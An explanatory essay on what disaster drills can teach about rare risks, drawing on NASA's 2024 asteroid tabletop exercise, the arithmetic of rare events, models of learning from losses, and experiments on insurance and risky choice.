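# Learning from Drills for Rare Disasters: What Repeated Practice Teaches and Whether It Helps AI Safety Teams

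## What a disaster drill can teach and why rare disasters teach little

A disaster drill is a rehearsal of the response to a disaster. Governments, hospitals and airlines hold drills because real disasters are too rare for most people to learn how to respond from experience, and safety teams that prepare for serious AI incidents have the same problem. Planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids on course for Earth, is one of the clearest examples. On 2 and 3 April 2024, about 95 people met at a laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, or joined online, to work through a scenario in which an asteroid was discovered that could devastate a region or a whole country. They came from NASA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the State Department, the United Nations and several foreign space agencies. None of them had dealt with such an impact before, and they probably never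 will.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes a two-day exercise in which the organisers announced that an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038. The asteroid was most likely between 100 and 320 metres across, but could be as small as 60 or as large as 800, and no telescope would be able to observe it for the next seven months. An impact could affect anywhere from nobody to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000 across the modelled impacts. Participants presented three options to senior leaders: wait for the telescopes, start building a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid (roughly $200–400 million), or start building a more capable one to travel alongside it ($800 million to $1 billion). The scenario was set at a single moment in 2024, so the exercise ended without anyone learning whether the asteroid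 would have hit.

Emergency managers call an event like this a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in a scenario without carrying out any physical or technical response. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's guide to designing exercises, uses "drill" only for a practical test of a single operation or function. Larger rehearsals include functional exercises, in which staff respond in real time but usually only pretend to move people and equipment, and full-scale exercises, in which they actually move them, often across several agencies. Here, "drill" has its looser everyday meaning and covers all of these, including tabletop exercises.

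Most drills end with an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change. At the asteroid exercise, the facilitators held short ones, called "hotwashes", at the end of nearly every session. Evaluators normally then write a report that, according to FEMA, documents strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. The asteroid exercise's 2024 report listed 13 gaps. The previous exercise, two years earlier, had produced a list of 11, and by 2024 the agencies had made progress on some but not all of them.

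### Odds, money and skill

A drill might teach people how often a disaster happens (its base rate), whether to pay in advance for protection against it, or how to respond when it comes. "Preparedness" can refer to all three, but the asteroid exercise is a useful example for separating them because its results on each were quite different.

The exercise could not reveal the base rate of asteroid threats, because the organisers scheduled the threat themselves. NASA and FEMA have held five of these asteroid exercises since 2013, and a participant who judged by that record alone would expect a threatened impact about every two years. NASA describes a large impact as highly unlikely for the foreseeable future. Knowledge of the true rate comes largely from sky surveys, which are far from finished. Astronomers estimate that there are about 25,000 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and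 had found only some 43% of them at the time of the exercise, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer emeritus, called this incomplete count the "largest gap", according to *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024). Agencies can close that gap with telescopes but not with more tabletop exercises. Organisers have to learn the base rate from other sources, but they can then pass it on to participants, and a simulation that runs through many quiet years at that rate may even give people a feel for it.

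Participants broadly endorsed a reconnaissance mission and nobody spoke against one, but the senior US leaders in the room predicted that Congress would be unlikely to fund it until the probability of impact reached 100%. One participant wrote on a feedback form that Congress would make them wait, whatever they themselves preferred. The fictional scenario gave a 72% chance of an impact that would affect 270,000 people on average, or about 194,000 people in expectation. The leaders were only forecasting what Congress would do, and participants gave up nothing by endorsing a mission. Still, the exercise suggests that one reason a drill may fail to change spending is that the people who control the budget may not be the people who attend.

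The clearest lessons were about the response itself. Some participants arrived believing that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a UN-endorsed body, decides which mission to fly, and understood that it only advises once somebody explained it. Many also began by regarding 14 years as a generous warning, but changed their minds during the exercise after hearing that a fly-by craft typically takes three years to build and the more capable kind takes five. Both lessons are useful to learn before a real asteroid threat. The exercise's headline figure, that 91% of those who completed feedback forms agreed they left feeling better prepared, is weaker evidence. The forms drew 41 responses on average from about 95 attendees, and they measured how prepared people felt rather than how well they would perform.

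Success on one of the three therefore does not show success on another. A town may buy flood barriers and have nobody who can put them up. A hospital team may handle a crisis flawlessly in the simulator but badly misjudge how often it occurs. That error may do no harm at the bedside, but it matters a good deal to whoever decides how much of the drug to stock. There is also no reason to expect the same kind of practice to improve all three. Repetition under time pressure, for example, might greatly improve skill without improving anyone's estimate of the odds.

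### A single play and a one-shot choice

The 2024 exercise was a single play, meaning one run through a simulated disaster. For learning, a replay means the same people going through the same kind of disaster again. Although the exercise was the fifth in its series, probably few participants had had a replay. The 2022 exercise gave participants six months' warning and concentrated on domestic agencies, while the 2024 exercise gave them 14 years and included foreign agencies for the first time.

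Suppose a homeowner reads that her street has a 1% chance of flooding each year and decides, once, whether to buy insurance. She has no earlier choices of her own to learn from, and she gets no feedback on this one. A drill differs from this kind of one-shot choice because a single play may contain dozens of decisions, with new information between them and a discussion at the end.

This matters because the claim that "single-play learning fails" can mean either of two things:

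- People who have gone through a simulated disaster once have learned too little from it, and replaying it would make them measurably better.
- People who choose once about a rare risk choose worse than people who choose repeatedly and see the results.

The claim about replays and the claim about repeated choices need different evidence. The first is wrong if people tested after one run do as well as people tested after several. The second could be wrong because repetition might make the choices worse. If the risk is rare, nearly all the results that people see are uneventful. Robert Meyer, who studies decisions about risk at the Wharton School, describes some evidence for this in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (2012). In an experiment by Shafran, participants knew the exact odds of every gamble but still acted as if the latest outcomes had changed those odds. Replaying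 a disaster could therefore help even if repeated choice under a rare risk does not.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If a disaster has probability *p* of striking each year, independently of other years, the chance of no disaster in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of 1% a year over 30 years, this is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. So about 74% of people exposed to this risk see no disaster in 30 years.

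The other 26% do not learn the right rate either. Out of 100 people estimating the risk from personal experience alone, about 22 would see exactly one disaster and put the rate at one in 30, more than three times the true rate. About 4 would see two or more and put it higher still, while the remaining 74 would put it at zero. Every one of these estimates is wrong, even though their average is correct.

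| Annual risk | Chance of seeing no disaster in 30 years | Quiet years needed to rule out a higher risk, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | about 30 |
| 2% | 55% | about 150 |
| 1% | 74% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 97% | about 3,000 |

The last column uses a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If *n* years have passed without a disaster, the upper limit is the annual risk *p* at which a quiet spell that long would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Thirty quiet years, at the edge of that range, give an upper limit of 10% (the exact figure is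 9.5%). Someone with only that evidence cannot rule out an annual risk almost ten times the true 1%.

The limit misleads people who treat it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant and that somebody would have noticed the event had it occurred. Both assumptions hold better in a drug trial than on a flood plain.

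Anaesthetists face this problem with malignant hyperthermia, a severe inherited reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs. It killed 80% of the patients who had it in the 1960s and kills about 10% now that doctors have an effective treatment. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* puts its incidence at one in 15,000 anaesthetised children and between one in 50,000 and one in 100,000 adults. Even at the higher adult rate, an anaesthetist who treats 500 adults a year for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing a case. The survey *National insights on malignant hyperthermia* found a similar pattern among Italian professionals, 31% of whom had seen one. The comparison is loose because not all respondents were at the end of their careers, and those who had seen a case may have been keener to answer. Still, most respondents could only have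 practised handling a case in a simulator.

Pooling records from many towns can make up for how rarely a disaster strikes any one of them. A hundred towns observed for 30 years supply 3,000 town-years, and if none of them has had a disaster, the upper limit on the annual chance of one in a town falls to 0.1%. *Missing data as data* notes that the interval around zero shrinks in proportion to the number of reports. Pooling works only if the towns face similar risks and their disasters are independent. Disasters in neighbouring towns on a hurricane coast are not independent, because the towns can share the same storms and quiet seasons.

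### Good decisions and lucky ones

When disasters are rare, outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a decision was good. Suppose a household has a 1% chance each year of losing $200,000 and can remove that risk by spending $1,000 a year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the protection is worth twice its price, even before counting how much worse it is to be ruined than to be slightly poorer. Over 30 years, a protected household spends $30,000, while an unprotected one loses $60,000 on average. But 74% of unprotected households lose nothing and finish $30,000 ahead of the protected ones, so ranking households by results would put most of those that made the worse decision at the top.

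For this reason Meyer holds that a risky decision should be judged only by the information available at the time. Disasters are rare enough that an unprotected household can easily escape harm by luck, even if it decided badly. By the same reasoning, a decision that looks foolish may have been sensible. For example, households often drop their flood insurance after a few quiet years. They may have forgotten the flood, but Meyer notes that they may equally be correcting a purchase they made in a fright.

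The problem is sharpest with near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines these as good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes last-minute rescues, which people also call near misses. When a storm turns away an hour before landfall, residents could conclude either that their town is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from such events than from obvious failures. This makes sense, since nothing was broken and nobody has to explain anything.

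Successful protection also makes its value hard to learn, a problem called hidden feedback. When storm shutters hold, their owner sees an undamaged house, much as she would have if no storm had come, and she has to imagine the damage they prevented. People therefore seldom see the benefits of prudence, and Meyer suggests that effective protection may even undermine itself, as owners lose sight of why they bought it.

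A drill can help with this, because the organisers can show participants the damage that missing protection would have prevented. But the organisers also choose the outcome, so getting through a drill unharmed is no better evidence of good judgement than getting through a year without a disaster. The asteroid exercise avoided this problem by stopping before the asteroid either hit or missed. Those who favoured launching a spacecraft therefore had to defend the choice on the odds, the cost, and the date after which the mission would no longer have been possible.

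## What models of learning predict for rare losses

People who live with a rare risk must repeatedly decide whether to pay for protection, and researchers have several models of how past outcomes shape the next decision. The models differ on how a disaster, a quiet year or a drill affects that decision, and therefore on whether a drill is worth holding. They cover how people judge the odds and make decisions about money, but not how people get better at the response itself, which practice may well improve for other reasons.

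### The storm shutter game

Meyer sets out the simplest model as a game. A homeowner lives in a town with occasional windstorms. At the start of each season she can pay *c* to put up shutters that prevent all damage. If a storm comes and she has no shutters, she loses a larger sum, *l*. The chance of a storm, *p*, is the same every year and high enough that paying for shutters every year is the best long-run policy.

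The homeowner does not work this out. She learns by trial and error, and her probability of putting up shutters in year *t* follows a rule of a kind that psychologists have used since the 1950s to describe learning by association:

P(t) = αP(t − 1) + (1 − α)x(t − 1)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is her inertia, or how much of last year's habit she keeps. The rest of the weight goes to *x*, which measures how strongly last year's events favored shutters. After a storm, *x* is 1. After a quiet year, *x* is *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly she is influenced by imagining the loss she could have had.

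Meyer's example uses *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.2 and α = 0.6. One year in five has a storm and gives *x* = 1, while the other four give *x* = 0.2, so the average of *x* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. P is a weighted average of past values of *x*, so its long-run mean is also *p* + (1 − *p*)*d* = 0.36. (Meyer's working paper mistakenly prints the formula as *pd* + (1 − *p*), which would give 0.84.) The homeowner therefore protects her house in about 36% of years, although she should do so every year.

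Her behaviour also swings from year to year, even though the risk of a storm is 20% every year. Suppose she starts at 0.36 and a storm comes. The next year her probability is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.62. Three quiet years then bring it down to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.29, and it would settle at 0.2 if no more storms came.

In this model, a longer memory would not help her on average. With α = 0.9, a storm lifts her only from 0.36 to 0.42 and the effect fades more slowly, so the mean stays at 0.36. The mean does depend on *d*, which is how forcefully she imagines losses. If she imagined them as forcefully as she felt real ones (*d* = 1), she would end up protecting the house every year. Imagined losses matter more when disasters are rarer. With a 1% risk and *d* still at 0.2, the mean is 0.208, and real storms contribute almost nothing to it.

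Meyer also plots a version in which imagined losses have a stronger effect as real losses accumulate. The homeowner still backslides after quiet spells, but she gradually converges on putting up shutters every year. Meyer does not claim to know which version is more realistic. News of disasters elsewhere might keep people imagining losses during quiet years. But a long quiet spell might also persuade them that the danger has passed, and the cost of protection always comes before the benefit.

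### Drills as imagined losses

A drill makes people imagine a loss, so it is natural to model the drill as an increase in *d*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the town holds a drill every fourth year, and the drill raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 for that year only. The average value of *d* is then 0.35, and mean protection rises from 0.36 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48.

Most of the gain from a drill comes early. Averaged over storms and quiet years, protection is 0.58 in the year after a drill, then 0.49, 0.44 and 0.41 in the next three years, before the next drill takes effect. Over all later years, each drill adds about half a year of protection. Drilling every year would raise mean protection to 0.84.

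This illustration probably overstates the effect of drills. It assumes that the tenth drill affects people as much as the first, and that a staged storm can lead someone to pay for shutters. A value of 0.8 would mean that a drill has most of the effect of a real storm, which seems unlikely for two days in a conference room. But the illustration shows that a drill could fail to change average behaviour much even if it worked very well on the day.

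### A learner who makes no mistakes

The storm shutter homeowner is plainly making a mistake, but a Bayesian learner may behave in much the same way while reasoning correctly. Such a learner starts with beliefs about how large the risk might be and revises them exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

In *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017), participants owned a digital property worth $30. Its annual risk of disaster was either 5% or 15%, but participants did not know which. A disaster was equally likely to destroy half the property's value or all of it.

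Suppose a Bayesian begins by thinking that the annual risk of disaster is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. A disaster is three times as likely under the higher risk, so one disaster triples the odds on that risk, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. A year without a disaster is slightly more likely under the lower risk (95% against 85%), so it multiplies the odds on the higher risk by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. About ten such years cancel the effect of one disaster, because 0.895¹⁰ is about one-third.

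The cheapest insurance premium in the experiment was $2.25, the fair price if the two risks are equally likely. After one disaster, the Bayesian puts the annual risk at 12.5% and the expected loss at $2.81, so insurance at that price is a bargain. After ten quiet years, her expected loss has fallen back to just under $2.25, and she would cancel the policy if she cared only about average returns. She still remembers the disaster and has given it exactly the right weight, though a neighbour might say she had forgotten it. So a fall in protection after quiet years is not in itself irrational.

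The two learners treat the order of events differently. If the underlying risk is constant, the Bayesian gives one disaster in 20 years the same weight whether it happened last year or at the start. The storm shutter homeowner reacts strongly to a storm last year but hardly at all to one 19 years ago. Royal's participants were closer to the Bayesian in this respect. A Bayesian who already knew the risk for certain would not react to outcomes at all.

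Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, prove that a Bayesian, who updates correctly on evidence, lowers her estimate of a risk after every period without an event and, under plausible conditions, takes less care as a result. They argue that this happened before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a catastrophe, and estimates of the chance of one ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

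The effect is stronger for people who know less. Suppose an engineer and an operator both put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, but the engineer's belief rests on the equivalent of 1,000 earlier runs and the operator's on only 100. After another 100 runs without a failure, the engineer's estimate falls to about 0.9% and the operator's to 0.5%. Both have reasoned soundly from the evidence they had. Benoît and Dubra argue that experts can fairly easily pass on their best estimate, but not how much evidence supports it, so operators lower their estimates too far after a run of successes. Drill organisers who tell participants the base rate should probably also tell them how much evidence it rests on. Otherwise, a few years without a disaster may lead participants to underestimate the risk.

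### Remembering only a few cases

Both learners described so far use their whole history, though the homeowner gives most of it very little weight. A rival account holds that people draw on only a few past cases each time they choose. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues proposed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* as one reason people underweight rare events, meaning they choose as if those events were less likely than they are.

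In the experiment, 100 students made choices such as whether to lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average, and it resembles paying for insurance. Of the students who read a description of the odds, 64% took the sure loss. Others had to learn the odds by clicking two buttons as many times as they liked and watching the results, and only 28% of them took the sure loss. They clicked a median of only 15 times across both buttons. Averaged over the problems, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability.

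Small samples tend to underrepresent rare events because a sample can exceed the expected count by more than it can fall short of it. Of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times at a 10% risk, about 392 will see the event fewer than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often. The imbalance grows with fewer draws or a rarer event. At a 5% risk, five remembered rounds contain no disaster 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Erev points out in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that at this risk, most samples contain no disaster until they reach 14 rounds. At a 1% risk, the threshold is 69 rounds.

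The arithmetic that makes quiet decades common also applies to what a person recalls. She may have lived through 100 rounds, five of them disasters, and may remember them all. If she thinks of only five rounds when she decides, 77% of the time none of them will be a disaster. More experience would not help her, because she would still think of only five rounds. The other 23% of the time, disasters make up at least a fifth of her sample, and she is likely to be far too cautious.

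Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, tested whether this describes people better than the storm shutter rule does. They used choices by 246 online participants, who repeatedly picked one of three keys and saw how many points each would have earned. Two of the keys carried a small chance of losing 20 points. One model updated a running average after each result, much as Meyer's homeowner does. The other averaged a few randomly chosen past rounds. The researchers fitted both models to each person's choices under some payoffs, then predicted the same person's choices under others. Random sampling predicted better for 64% of people, mainly because the running average model overstated how strongly they react to the latest result. The running average did at least as well for the other 36%, and both models underestimated how often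 people repeat their last choice.

Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, report that people are least sensitive to a rare loss three rounds after it and most sensitive 11 to 16 rounds after it. This timing is harder to reconcile with the storm shutter rule, which predicts that caution peaks just after a loss and then fades steadily. Erev and Marx attribute the delay to people looking for past moments that resemble the present one. In a task with a 10% chance of losing 10 points, someone at round 64 whose last three rounds had no loss has about 44 similar moments to draw on, while someone who has just had a loss has fewer than five. A sample that small is likely to make the risky option look good.

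*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports the same wave in human choices on such a task. People took the risky option 71% of the time, although it lost slightly on average. Two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, took it even more often, but a loss changed their choices sharply in the next round and had almost no effect by the round after that. Average choices therefore cannot show which kind of learning produced them.

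These results don't establish a timetable for drills. The rounds in the experiments were seconds apart, and there is no good reason to read "three rounds later" as "three years later".

### Lessons that choices hide

Sometimes a person's own choices limit what she can learn. Denrell and March (2001) call one form of this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Someone who gets a bad result from an option tends to avoid it, so if the result was a fluke, she never finds out and keeps underestimating the option. Someone who gets a misleadingly good result tries the option again and soon corrects her overestimate.

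Learners can underestimate an option even if bad early results only make them try it less often. In an example from Denrell (2020), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if her average is positive but only once more if it is negative. Her final estimate is the average of all her results. If the later results average zero, an early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.14 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

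The hot stove effect tends to make people too cautious about rare disasters, whereas small samples usually make them not cautious enough. A shipping company that loses a vessel on its first voyage along a new route may abandon the route for good. The effect is weaker on a flood plain, where an insured household can still see that the river stayed low. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, treat feedback about the option not taken as one factor in whether the effect appears. They also note that caution tends to fade when people cannot avoid the activity. Young drivers who had been in a severe collision made fewer hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months, but in the third month their riskier habits began to return.

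A bad experience can also make people avoid the protection itself. A town that evacuates at great expense for a storm that turns away may ignore the next warning, and so never learn that most warnings are worth heeding. A team that tries a new procedure in a drill and does it badly may drop the procedure, even though a second attempt would have gone well. Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* suggest that this problem is worst for learners who give recent results a lot of weight or nearly always choose whatever currently looks best. Organisers would correct it by rerunning the drill and requiring the team to use the option it had abandoned.

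Hidden feedback pushes towards too little protection. The basic storm shutter model leaves it out, since a storm counts as 1 whether or not the shutters were up. As another illustration, suppose the homeowner treats a storm that did her no harm as a quiet year, so *x* is 1 only when a storm hits an unprotected house. Mean protection *M* must then satisfy *M* = *d* + *p*(1 − *M*)(1 − *d*), which gives 0.31 instead of 0.36.

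Better feedback would not always keep people careful. Benoît and Dubra's learner sees every fault, including those that inspection caught in time, but she still takes less care when faults stop appearing. Showing people the damage they avoided may also fail, since it did not raise later protection in Meyer's own experiments.

### Predictions for single plays and replays

The comparison below covers people whose only experience of disaster is a simulated one, and it counts each run as much as a real year. The storm shutter figures start from 0.36 and assume that a simulated disaster has a force of 0.8, as in the earlier illustration. The small-sample figures assume that people remember 20 quiet years and draw on five cases at a time when they decide. The Bayesian starts with even odds that the risk is 5% or 15%.

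| Model | Single play with a disaster | Three runs, each with a disaster | Three runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm shutter rule (chance of protecting) | Rises to 0.54 | Rises to 0.70 | Falls to 0.23 |
| Bayesian, organisers scripted the outcome | No change | No change | No change |
| Bayesian, outcome drawn at the true risk (belief in the 15% risk) | Rises to 75% | Rises to 96% | Falls to 42% |
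| Small samples (chance that a disaster comes to mind) | Rises from 0 to 22% | Rises to 50% | Stays at 0 |
| Hot stove effect | A response that fails may be dropped | Corrects this if people have to try it again | No correction, as nobody uses the response |
| Hidden feedback | Protection that works gets little credit | Helps if one run leaves the protection out | Nothing to see |

The storm shutter rule and the small-samples account both predict that replays with disasters will increase protection, but they differ on how long the increase will last. Under the storm shutter rule, three real quiet years would bring people who had played once down to 0.27 and those who had played three times down to 0.31, so the two extra runs would make almost no difference by then. Under the small-samples account, three quiet years would only lower the chance of a disaster coming to mind from 50% to about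 46%. A study that tested people only on the day of the exercise could not distinguish between the two accounts.

Going through a scripted disaster, however many times, does not change a Bayesian's estimate of how likely a real one is, though she may learn from it how bad a real one would be. People who raise their estimate afterward are making an error, even if it leads them to buy protection they should have had anyway.

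None of these models predicts that runs without a disaster will increase protection, and some predict that they will reduce it. This is a problem for organisers who want people to learn the base rate from experience, because an accurate simulation of a 1% annual risk is almost all years without a disaster. Participants might understand the odds better but be less willing to pay for protection. That could be the right result for anyone who had overestimated the risk.

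## Experiments on repeated choices about a known rare risk

People who read that a loss has a 1% chance and choose once usually give it more weight than its probability warrants, while people who learn about the risk by watching outcomes usually give it less, even though both may know roughly the same odds. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It matters for drills because an organiser can either state the odds or let people play through many rounds, and this choice may affect how willing people are to pay for protection.

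In an early experiment of this kind, published by Barron and Erev in 2003, people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw the result after each choice. One button always paid 3, while the other paid 4 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest. According to Hertwig and colleagues, 63% chose the riskier button, compared with 20% in an older study whose participants read a description of the same options. The chance of getting nothing deterred people much less once they had got used to winning than when they had only read about it.

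This difference could have come from choosing many times or from seeing outcomes instead of reading about them. Hertwig and colleagues could separate these explanations because their students made only one choice after sampling the buttons. Across six pairs of options, the choices of students who sampled and students who read the odds differed by 36 percentage points on average. The samplers also chose much as Barron and Erev's participants had (the correlation was 0.93). So watching a run of outcomes in which a rare event seldom appears is enough to make people underweight it, even if they choose only once.

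*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues among the studies showing that people who learn from choices and feedback do not learn to avoid rare losses.

### When the sample is not misleading

Perhaps the gap arises because people choose sensibly on the evidence they have, but small samples happen to leave out rare events. In Hertwig's experiment, 25 students sampled a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Twelve of them saw the loss less than 10% of the time, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

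Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested whether people underweight rare events even when the sample they see matches the true odds. They adjusted the prizes for each of 121 students until the student was about indifferent between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as a 10% chance of $40. Some students then read a description of the two options. Others emptied two boxes of 100 balls, one ball at a time, with paper to keep a tally, before choosing a box for a single paid draw. Students who had seen every ball chose the long shot 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who read the odds. The rare outcome was a win, so underweighting it made people pass up the long shot.

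Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed the 2003 data using only the roughly half of participants who had seen the rare event about as often as its probability implied. In four of the six problems, their choices did not differ significantly from those of the full group. In the other two, they chose the better option more often than the full group, but still less than half the time.

Another experiment is more relevant to disasters because the rare outcome was a loss. Twenty-four students each chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20, which also loses 3 points on average. All of them faced the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses, and saw the results of both options after every choice. They took the gamble in 74% of rounds. From round 51, the researchers asked them to estimate the chance of a large loss in the next round. The average estimate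 was 27%, although large losses had occurred in only about 16% of rounds so far. At a 27% chance, the gamble would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round, more than the certain loss of 3, but the students took it 80% of the time from round 51 on.

The experiment was small, and only five of the 15 losses fell in the second half, so gambling cost less than paying to avoid the loss in that half. Still, the result casts doubt on changing spending by teaching people the base rate, because these students already overestimated the chance of a loss and most of the time would not pay to avoid it.

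### Paying for protection, once or every year

Shafran told participants the exact odds of a loss, which most people in these experiments had to work out for themselves, and then asked them repeatedly whether to pay for protection. Some faced a rare, severe loss and others a more common, milder one that cost the same on average. As Royal recounts, those who faced the rare loss took more risks. They also seldom tried changing their choice, since they had few losses to react to.

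Royal's own experiment is unusual because the same people made both one-shot and repeated choices about the same kind of risk. Its 156 students began with eight digital properties, each at either the 5% or the 15% risk. For each property, they looked at a 19-year record of disasters and decided whether to insure it in year 20, with no feedback during the round. They then owned a single property for up to 50 years. They could not buy insurance for the first 19 years, but any of those years could determine their pay, so by year 20 they had lived through a record instead of just reading one. From then on, they decided each year whether to insure and saw what happened.

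After adjusting for the number of past disasters, students were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to insure in the one-shot choices than in the repeated ones. But they were also learning the odds over the repeated choices. Among those whose property had the 5% risk, the share who insured fell from 44% in year 20 to 27% in year 50, while among those with the 15% risk it rose from 57% to 64%. Royal reports that the median estimate of the risk also converged on the true figure. The students had a much better chance to learn the odds from experience than they would with a truly rare disaster. Even the safer properties suffered 2.5 disasters on average in 50 years, whereas at a risk of 1% a year, about 60% of owners would have seen none.

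Insuring less was not necessarily a worse decision. The premium was $7.50 for 124 of the 156 students. A disaster destroyed three-quarters of a $30 property on average, so even at the higher risk the expected loss was about $3.38 a year. Most students who went without insurance could expect to save money, though someone who particularly disliked risk might still have wanted it.

Royal attributes the lower caution to inertia. After allowing for the evidence, a student who had insured the year before was about 12 percentage points more likely to insure again. Inertia can also keep people uninsured. If disasters are rare, someone who thinks of buying insurance only after one will usually be uninsured, and habit will tend to keep her that way. Once Royal's model allowed for inertia, students appeared about as averse to risk in the repeated choices as in the one-shot ones. The cause of the inertia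 is less clear. The repeated choices came after the one-shot choices, and Royal concedes that tired students may have repeated their answers to save effort.

Students also gave disasters that could reduce their own pay three to four times the weight of disasters they had only read about. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from barely any extra weight to nearly seven times as much. If a similar difference holds outside the laboratory, reading about other people's disasters would be a weak substitute for going through one.

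### Whether the latest disaster counts for more

Royal also estimated how much of a disaster's influence survives from one year to the next. A value of 1 means old disasters count as much as new ones, and a lower value means their influence fades. The estimate was 1.00 in the one-shot choices and 1.01 in the repeated ones, each with a margin of about 0.02. Students bought more insurance after a disaster, but no more than a Bayesian would have.

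Other experiments have found that recent outcomes affect choices more than earlier ones. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Shafran found that people protected themselves more after a recent loss, and Meyer found the same in simulated hurricanes.

Part of the disagreement comes from what participants knew. In both experiments, protection jumped after a disaster. This was a mistake for Shafran's participants, who knew the exact odds, but Royal's students did not know which risk they faced, so a disaster gave them evidence about it. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell which group was reasoning well.

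The display may matter too. Royal's students had an on-screen log of every past disaster, whereas Hertwig's saw each outcome once and had to remember it. People can more easily give a 20-year-old disaster its full weight when the record is in front of them. No experiment described here varied only the log, so this is only a plausible explanation, but drill organisers could easily try showing one.

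### Three villages

Liang and colleagues combined seven experiments in which 841 students in total played a game about where to live. In each of 400 rounds, a student chose a house in one of three villages. The safe village paid 10 points a round. The two risky villages paid about 15, but a house in either had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster, which cost hundreds of points. Disasters struck one risky village about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of its houses, while they struck the other about once in 10 rounds and hit 9% of its houses. All these odds stayed on the screen throughout.

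For half of the game, a disaster took away about 541 points, which made the three villages equally good on average. Students chose a risky village 59% of the time. For the other half, the loss rose to about 819 points, so a house in a risky village earned an average of 7.5 points a round, compared with 10 in the safe village. Students chose a risky village less often, but still 48% of the time, even though the screen showed them everything they needed to work out that the safe village was better on average.

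Of the 681 students who suffered at least one disaster, 70% paid a small fee to move house in the round after their first. Many of them moved within the same village, which did not reduce their risk. After a disaster that hit most of the village, 52% left it, compared with 28% after one that hit only a few houses, even though the risk to any one house was the same. Only 31% and 21%, respectively, moved to the safe village. People seem to have reacted to how bad the disaster looked as well as to their own danger.

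The game also had near misses, in which a disaster hit other houses in the village but spared the student's own. Near misses raised the share of students who moved by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, widespread disasters and by 8 points in the other village. Direct hits raised it by 53 and 45 points, respectively. Disasters in a different village had no detectable effect, so reminding students that disasters happen was not enough to make them move.

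Repeated disasters taught students little more about avoiding the next one than a single disaster did. Among the 261 students who suffered three or more disasters, 18% moved to the safe village after the first, 18% after the second and 21% after the last. These students were more inclined to take risks than the others, and they could be hit again only if they were living in a risky village.

### Telling people more

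An early result from the village game suggested that giving people more information to counter the complacency that experience may cause could backfire. *Disaster reporting may encourage people to live in riskier places* (Newell, 2015) described three groups of players. The first heard only about disasters that hit their own house, the second about any in their village, and the third about those in both risky villages. The third group took the most risks. Newell attributed this to full reports mainly reminding people that nothing bad happens most of the time.

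The researchers later ran a preregistered replication of this result with 242 people, about twice as many as in the compared groups of the two original experiments combined. Liang and colleagues report that it did not show the predicted increase in risk-taking among people who had news from every village.

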